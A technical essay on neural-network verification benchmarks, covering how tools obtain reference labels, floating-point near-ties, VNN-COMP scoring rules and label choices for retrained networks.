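An unfiltered benchmark can also lack misclassified images. For a network with 99.4% accuracy, a random sample of 100 images has about a 55% chance of containing none. The auditor can then choose a misclassified image from outside the benchmark, run the generation script on it and read the label in the new file. One such image is enough if the script treats all images alike.

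When running the network is difficult, published results can help identify which label a benchmark used. A sound tool can prove a query only if its label is the class the network predicts. If a proved query's label differs from the dataset's, that label must have come from a prediction or from a corrected dataset.

### How verification tools get the label

A benchmark's reference labels can change when researchers move it between tools, because some tools take a class number as input and others can compute the network's prediction themselves.

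The MATLAB function *verifyNetworkRobustness* takes a network, lower and upper input bounds, and a label. It doesn't receive the centre input, so the user has to choose the label. The MathWorks documentation describes a network as robust if its predicted class does not change between the bounds, which is stability. A network can meet this description on an image it misclassifies, even though it is not robust there with respect to the dataset label. To check stability, the user needs to pass the network's prediction as the label.

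Bosman and colleagues provide VERONA, a Python package for measuring robustness distributions. According to VERONA's *How to guides*, a custom verifier receives a "verification context" and a radius, so the label is not a separate argument. Their paper gives every input a correct label but defines a counterexample as an input whose predicted class differs from the prediction for the original input. The correct label and the predicted class agree in the paper's experiments, which use only correctly classified images. A user who adds misclassified images would need to check which class the context passes to the verifier.

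| Tool | Input that determines the label | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, as used in VNN-COMP | A specification file | The author of the file |
| Vehicle | An image and a label | The user, from the dataset in the tutorial |
| DNNV | A property that can contain the network's prediction at the centre | The tool computes it if the property asks for the prediction |
| MATLAB's function | Bounds and a label | The user |
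| Marabou, in the satellite study | Bounds and a target class | The user, from the classifier's own output |

The verifier ERAN also works with prediction labels, since Liu and colleagues used it to measure the stability of misclassified digits.

### Near-ties and rounding

A network's prediction can depend on the computer that runs it. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity explain that floating-point sums depend on precision and on the order of the terms. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Hardware that adds numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next, so a network can give different outputs for the same input.

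These differences usually matter only for images whose two highest logits are almost equal. The builder can use the recorded lead to find these images and run them several times, on more than one machine if possible. The misclassified sign w has a lead of 0.04, which is small compared with the other signs' leads but far larger than ordinary rounding errors.

The 2025 contest shows that tiny differences can affect many results. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored it with a tolerance of one millionth for counterexamples, 433 accepted proofs in the regular track became wrong answers. SobolBox accounted for 382 of them, but its proofs are not sound anyway. The other 51 came from NNV (19), CORA (18), NeuralSAT (12) and PyRAT (2), and NNV fell behind nnenum in the ranking. These figures cover all kinds of properties and inputs throughout the allowed sets, so we can't tell from them how many centre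 inputs were near-ties.

For 2026, the organisers fixed the software versions used to check counterexamples and separated the input check from the output check. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the specification can change the problem so that a proof and a counterexample both seem correct. A counterexample must now satisfy the input bounds exactly. If it misses the output condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.

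Under this rule, if the reference class leads by only 0.00005 at the centre, a tool can earn full points by reporting the centre itself. Benchmark builders should therefore flag every image with a lead of 0.0001 or less and either remove it under a stated rule or accept that its query is trivial.

Szász and colleagues also show that someone can deliberately create large differences between computers. They built networks with hidden switches that respond to the precision or order of operations and can completely change the network's behaviour in one environment. All the verifiers they tested missed this, because a proof about exact arithmetic does not cover the deployed program. Prediction labels computed on the builder's machine could then be wrong for most inputs on the deployment machine. Comparing the two machines' predictions at the centre inputs would reveal a switch that flips most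 classes, but not one that affects only a few inputs.

### Compressed and retrained networks

When someone changes a network, the old query files still contain the old labels. Whether to keep them depends on the purpose of the new test. Suppose retraining changes the second logit of the example network from 2b to 1.5b. At w = (0.2, 0.52), the logits are now 0.4, 0.78 and 1.0, so the network correctly classifies the sign as "stop". Over the ball with ε = 0.1, the second logit stays below 0.94 and the first below 0.61.

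| Reference label for w | Result for the retrained network | What the query tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old prediction, class 1 | Counterexample, w itself | Whether the network still gives its old answer throughout the ball |
| New prediction, class 2 | Proved | Whether the new answer is stable |
| Dataset label, class 2 | Proved | Whether the network is right throughout the ball |

The original network's prediction is a useful label for a compressed network meant to replace the original without changing its behaviour, but a poor one for a network retrained to correct errors, because each correction counts as a failure. If the label is the new network's own prediction, the query still succeeds when compression turns a right answer into a stable wrong one. Dataset labels need no update, but the builder has to repeat the correctness filter because the new network may misclassify different images.

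Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, by Roy and colleagues, supports queries with several networks, so a builder can also ask whether the old and new networks give the same class for every input in the ball. Such a query covers inputs where the old network's predicted class changes, which a single stored label cannot do.

ReluSplitter keeps the original specification files, which is the right choice because its rewritten networks compute the same functions as the originals. The predicted label could differ only when the top two outputs are nearly tied, because a rewritten network performs different arithmetic and may round differently.

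### Gaps in the 2025 benchmark descriptions

None of the descriptions of image-classification benchmarks in the 2025 contest report states outright whether the script wrote the prediction or the dataset label into the files. For some of these benchmarks, other information shows that it doesn't matter which one was used.

| Benchmark | Information about the label | Can the choice matter? |
|---|---|---|
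| VGGNet16 | One randomly chosen image from each category used | Yes, no correctness check mentioned |
| Traffic signs | Three random images per network | Yes, no correctness check mentioned |
| MalBeWare | No description | Yes |
| CORA | No image in the set should be "incorrectly classified" | Yes, though the wording suggests dataset labels |
| Distribution shift | The classifier should be correct on all generated images | Yes, though the wording suggests dataset labels |
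| ViT | Filters remove successful attacks and easy proofs | Only if the attack used predictions |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | A reference to the 2022 report, which mentions correct classification | Probably not |
| ReluSplitter | Files from four older benchmarks | Perhaps for Cifar Bias Field, whose description mentions no correctness check |
| MetaRoom | The class at the camera's starting position, where the networks are correct | No |

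The 2026 report repeats most of these descriptions unchanged and still doesn't describe MalBeWare, a benchmark for classifying malicious software. Ladner and colleagues list three networks, 50 specification files and 150 queries for it, so each file is probably used with all three networks, as in the CORA benchmark. If so, the file's single label may not match what every network predicts.

The traffic-sign benchmark's choice of label would be the easiest to check. Its description refers readers to a public repository for generating new files, and its least accurate network misclassifies 18.46% of the German test images. An auditor could generate a query for one of the misclassified images and see whether the script writes the dataset label or the network's prediction into it.
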